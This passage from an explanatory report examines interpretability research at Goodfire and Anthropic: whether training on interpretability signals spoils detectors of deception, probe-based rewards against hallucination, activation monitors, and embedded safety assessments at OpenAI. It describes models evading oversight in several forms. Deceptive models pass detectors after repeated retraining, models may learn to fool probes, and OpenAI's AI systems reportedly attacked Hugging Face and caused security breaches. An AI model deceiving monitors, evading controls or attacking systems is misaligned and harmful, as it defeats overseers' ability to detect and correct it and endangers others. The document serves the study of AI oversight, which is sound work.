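Amodei adds that even consulting the test repeatedly can spoil it, though more slowly. For example, a developer might have a detector that catches a deceptive model 90% of the time, and keep adjusting the training and retesting until a version passes. If the adjustments never cure the deception and each test is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. He therefore recommends using interpretability sparingly to guide changes while training an important model,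 and being very hesitant to train directly on interpretability outputs.

Goodfire is more willing than Anthropic to use interpretability in training. Amodei's essay argues that people can't stop AI progress but can steer it. In Goodfire's *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (2026), McGrath replies that developers are trying to steer without a clear view or reliable control. He proposes "intentional design", or using interpretability to control what a model learns as it trains. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, describes this as a new part of Goodfire's research agenda, alongside explaining already trained models.

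One of Goodfire's ideas is to intervene in the gradient, the calculation that determines how each training example changes a model's weights. Goodfire tries to split this change into parts with recognisable meanings and apply only the ones it wants. For example, training on users' ratings might make a model both clearer and more flattering, and a developer could apply only the part that makes it clearer.

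Critics call training against an interpretability tool "the most forbidden technique". The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* says Goodfire's approach seems structurally different because it doesn't punish a model for thoughts a detector has caught, but leaves open whether the difference is enough. It may not be, because if flattery still earns better ratings, training will keep favouring any form of it that Goodfire's labels miss.

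Goodfire has also used a model's internals as a reward, which is closer to what Amodei warned about. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried to make Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, invent fewer facts. They trained probes, small classifiers that read activations, to recognise claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model could correct or withdraw it, and the reward depended on how the probes scored the result. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, so the training alone does not account for all of the improvement. The trained model did about as well as the original on standard benchmarks.

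The researchers took two precautions in case the model merely learned to fool the probes. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's answers, so the new model could not earn rewards by changing its own activations. Because the new model could still have learned to write false claims that the probes missed, they also had a separate language model with web search check whether the claims were true.

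Goodfire's result is good evidence that training on interpretability signals can work when there is another way to measure success. Developers can look up whether a model's factual claims are true, but they have no comparable way to check whether it is secretly deceptive, which is the case that most worried Amodei. The result therefore doesn't overturn the test-set argument, but it suggests that developers could train on some signals safely if they kept others back for testing.

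Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has followed Amodei's advice with Claude, because it doesn't publish enough about its training. Its natural language autoencoders are consistent with the advice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train separate copies of Claude as the autoencoder, leaving the model under investigation unchanged, and the audit of Opus 4.6 used the tool as a test.

But Anthropic has explored something close to intentional design. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, found directions in two small open-weight models that corresponded to traits such as flattery. Adding the direction for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during training made the model less likely to acquire that trait, because the addition supplied the shift that the training data would otherwise have caused. The work didn't break Amodei's rule, which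 covers Anthropic's production models, but it shows that Anthropic is interested in the same possibilities as Goodfire.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team moved closer to Goodfire's practical interests during 2026. On 3 December, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

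One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly. The team's investigations of past incidents often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" or what in its situation led it to act as it did.

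Ho has long presented debugging problems like these as a use for Goodfire's tools. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment, which a developer would need to do before attempting intentional design. However, Lindsey describes using interpretability to catch misbehaviour during training as well as after release. If Anthropic repeatedly changes Claude's training in response, interpretability will lose its independence as a test, which is the slower problem that Amodei described.

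Anthropic's team has given less priority to finding a complete explanation of a model, while Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire have become more optimistic about it. The two programmes also still differ in how they want to use their findings. Anthropic's stated priorities are to monitor models and investigate their behaviour, whereas Goodfire wants to give developers direct control over what their models learn.

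## Can Goodfire be independent of the labs that fund and hire it?

Goodfire can do credible research while taking money from frontier labs, but it would struggle to audit a lab that was also its customer. Anthropic's stake is a minor part of the problem, because Anthropic owns only about 0.4% of Goodfire and can't take its money back. Relying on labs for revenue is a bigger threat, since a lab that dislikes Goodfire's findings can stop paying for its services. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside safety assessors, but the work looks more like contracting than auditing.

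### Researcher, contractor and auditor

How independent Goodfire needs to be depends on what it is doing. A researcher needs the freedom to choose questions and publish the answers, but who funds the work matters less when other people can check the results. For example, inneratom-ai could check Goodfire's claims about neurons because the test works on models that anyone can download.

When Goodfire sells research projects, it works as a contractor. The client sets the task and usually decides who sees the results. The client needs honest advice, but nobody expects a contractor to be independent of its client.

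An auditor tells the public whether to trust something the public can't inspect. To do that, it needs access, control over what it examines, the right to publish unwelcome findings, and an income that doesn't depend on its verdict. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

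### The case for lab money

Labs have money to spend on a field that is still very small, and they have the models that most need explaining. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad argues that Goodfire, as a company that does only interpretability, can raise more money than small academic and nonprofit groups and can study many kinds of model. A lab's interpretability team, by contrast, has to compete with the lab's other priorities and has an incentive to focus on the lab's own models.

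Goodfire's record supports the second point, since it has worked on language models from several developers as well as models of DNA. The first point is true of investors in general but barely applies to Anthropic, whose investment was so small that Goodfire could have done nearly everything it did without the money. Amodei's public endorsement may have helped Goodfire more, because it showed other investors and customers that a leading lab took the company seriously.

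Goodfire could replace an investor's money more easily than access to a lab's models, because only OpenAI can let it examine an unreleased OpenAI model. Working inside a lab could help settle one of the main doubts about Goodfire's research, which is whether its findings on open models apply to those at frontier labs. OpenAI's decision to give Goodfire access also suggests that it doesn't regard the company as an agent of Anthropic, its closest rival.

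### The case against

Very little published criticism of Goodfire concerns Anthropic's stake. Critics have mostly objected to Goodfire's plans to use interpretability in training, and to the possibility that its work will make AI more powerful. Both objections would apply even if Anthropic had never invested.

If Goodfire audited Claude, it would be judging a product made by one of its owners. It might soften a damaging finding to keep Anthropic's goodwill, or the public might suspect that it had. Goodfire could also be biased against Anthropic's main competitor, whose models it is now examining, because a harsh report could help Anthropic. Both worries are hypothetical so far, and Anthropic's small stake gives it little power to make either come true.

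Menlo Ventures has a stronger version of the same conflict because it has invested in both companies and one of its partners sits on Goodfire's board. Anthropic is much larger than Goodfire, so Menlo may have more to lose from a damaging finding about Claude than it could gain from Goodfire's reputation for candour. This is a reason for Goodfire to keep the Menlo partner out of any decision about auditing Anthropic.

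The argument about capabilities applies to lab money in general. A developer who understands why a model fails can make it safer, but also more useful and powerful. Goodfire openly describes its mission as building AI that is both safe and powerful. A commenter on Strad's post had heard third-hand that Goodfire's leaders were presenting the work to outsiders as a way to improve capabilities. This is weak evidence, especially as the commenter wasn't sure who had said it.

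Goodfire's defenders reply that labs will build more powerful models anyway, so it is better if they use methods that also make the models safer. This is reasonable if Goodfire's work improves safety more than it speeds up development, but nobody has measured either effect. Tom McGrath has committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence, but he declined to rule out selling to the leading labs, several of which are trying to automate AI research.

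Critics have also objected that Goodfire asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements. McGrath did not dispute this, and said that Goodfire's standard paperwork no longer includes them. Outsiders would often depend on current or former staff to learn that a customer had influenced a finding, and such agreements could discourage staff from telling them.

### OpenAI's attempt to buy Goodfire

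The biggest threat to Goodfire's independence so far came from OpenAI. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The two companies discussed a partnership or an acquisition for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February.

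The talks reportedly ended partly because Goodfire's executives saw more potential in selling to several developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Goodfire thought it could be more valuable on its own, and invites readers to judge its motives for themselves.

Earlier in the year, McGrath had argued that frontier labs were highly unlikely to become Goodfire's main customers. Each lab would want exclusive use of the technology, so a deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile. The labs would also have a strong incentive to develop the technology themselves and cut Goodfire out, because it was close to their own expertise. A critic replied that a startup like Goodfire would more probably partner with a lab and then be bought by it, a prediction that nearly came true within the year.

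A sale would have ended Anthropic's stake and given OpenAI complete control. Goodfire's researchers might have kept publishing, but OpenAI would have decided whether they could go on studying other companies' models. Anthropic could not have prevented the sale with half a percent of the shares. Menlo would have had to choose between a large profit on Goodfire and keeping a leading interpretability team away from Anthropic's rival. But an investor with no stake in Anthropic might also have preferred to wait for a higher price, so Goodfire's refusal is not evidence that Menlo protected Anthropic.

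Goodfire stayed independent, reportedly for a commercial reason that a better offer could overcome. Still, a company that wants to sell to several competing labs has to convince each of them that it won't favour the others or leak secrets. That gives Goodfire an incentive to treat labs equally, though not to be hard on them.

### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

OpenAI found another way to use Goodfire's skills, the embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside a lab with access to its models and records. Anthropic was the first of the two labs to pledge to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for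 outside assessors, one of which gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that evaluate AI models. Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible.

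Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish "learnings and findings" as the work progresses.

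Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He is still glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, and considers all four groups good choices. His description of Goodfire's role is fair. A contractor reports first to the client, who uses the findings to improve the product, whereas an auditor would have to tell the public whether the training was safe.

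It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire for the work. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually make people wait before moving between an assessor and the organisation it assesses. Cooling-off periods would do little about a rival's stake in Goodfire, or about Goodfire's interest in selling its platform to OpenAI after the assessment. Disclosure could help with both if Goodfire's disclosures are public.

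If Goodfire later audited the same models, it would also be checking its own advice. Suppose its researchers found a cause of deceptive behaviour and OpenAI changed the training to remove it. If Goodfire then examined the finished model with the same tools, those tools would no longer be the independent test that Amodei wanted. An outside group with different methods could better judge the result.

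### How Transluce's terms compare

Transluce's task is closer to an auditor's. It will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in detail.

| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitor and debug training, help with alignment | Judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
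| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | Findings as the work progresses | A final report, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
| Payment from OpenAI | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |

Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if the cuts meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management can't keep a bad finding from the people who oversee it.

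These terms protect Transluce's honesty better than they protect the scope of its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. It also approves the staff Transluce sends, partly to screen for conflicts of interest. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a lab's most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

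Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI have similar strengths and weaknesses. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

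Other researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss problems that official documents leave out. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

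By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits may leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Even an assessor with good publication rights may therefore have no definite findings to publish.

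### Revenue and the stake

Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire once. If Goodfire published something that embarrassed Anthropic, Anthropic could sell the shares or decline to invest again, but it could not take its money back from Goodfire. Goodfire has since raised far more, probably without Anthropic's help. A lab that buys Goodfire's services, however, can decide every year whether to continue, and one large project can be worth as much to Goodfire as Anthropic's whole investment.

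How much this matters depends on how many customers Goodfire has. Losing a lab that supplied half its revenue could force Goodfire to lay off staff, but it could risk offending one of ten customers that each supplied a tenth. Its plan to sell to several developers and its work for biology and materials companies therefore offer some protection. Goodfire could show how much by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from frontier labs.

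Spreading revenue across labs doesn't help if every lab would avoid an assessor with a reputation for publishing bad news. Refusing payment is a stronger safeguard. AVERI, which audits AI companies, goes further than Transluce's agreement for a single pilot by refusing cash from all frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It still accepts free model credits from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. Labs could withdraw those credits, or an assessor's access to their offices, so an unpaid auditor still depends on them to some extent.

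Assessors that depend on labs sometimes raise concerns publicly anyway. In November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of its models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to AI that improves itself. It is a useful precedent, although METR is a nonprofit and doesn't need to sell labs a product.

Goodfire can't easily copy AVERI, because it has investors who expect a return and labs are among the obvious buyers of its tools. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that the industry could pool money for audits. If labs paid into a common fund and someone else chose the auditors, a lab that Goodfire audited could not punish it by withholding its fee. Goodfire would still need to avoid auditing labs that were buying its other services. American law similarly bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting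 to public companies they audit.
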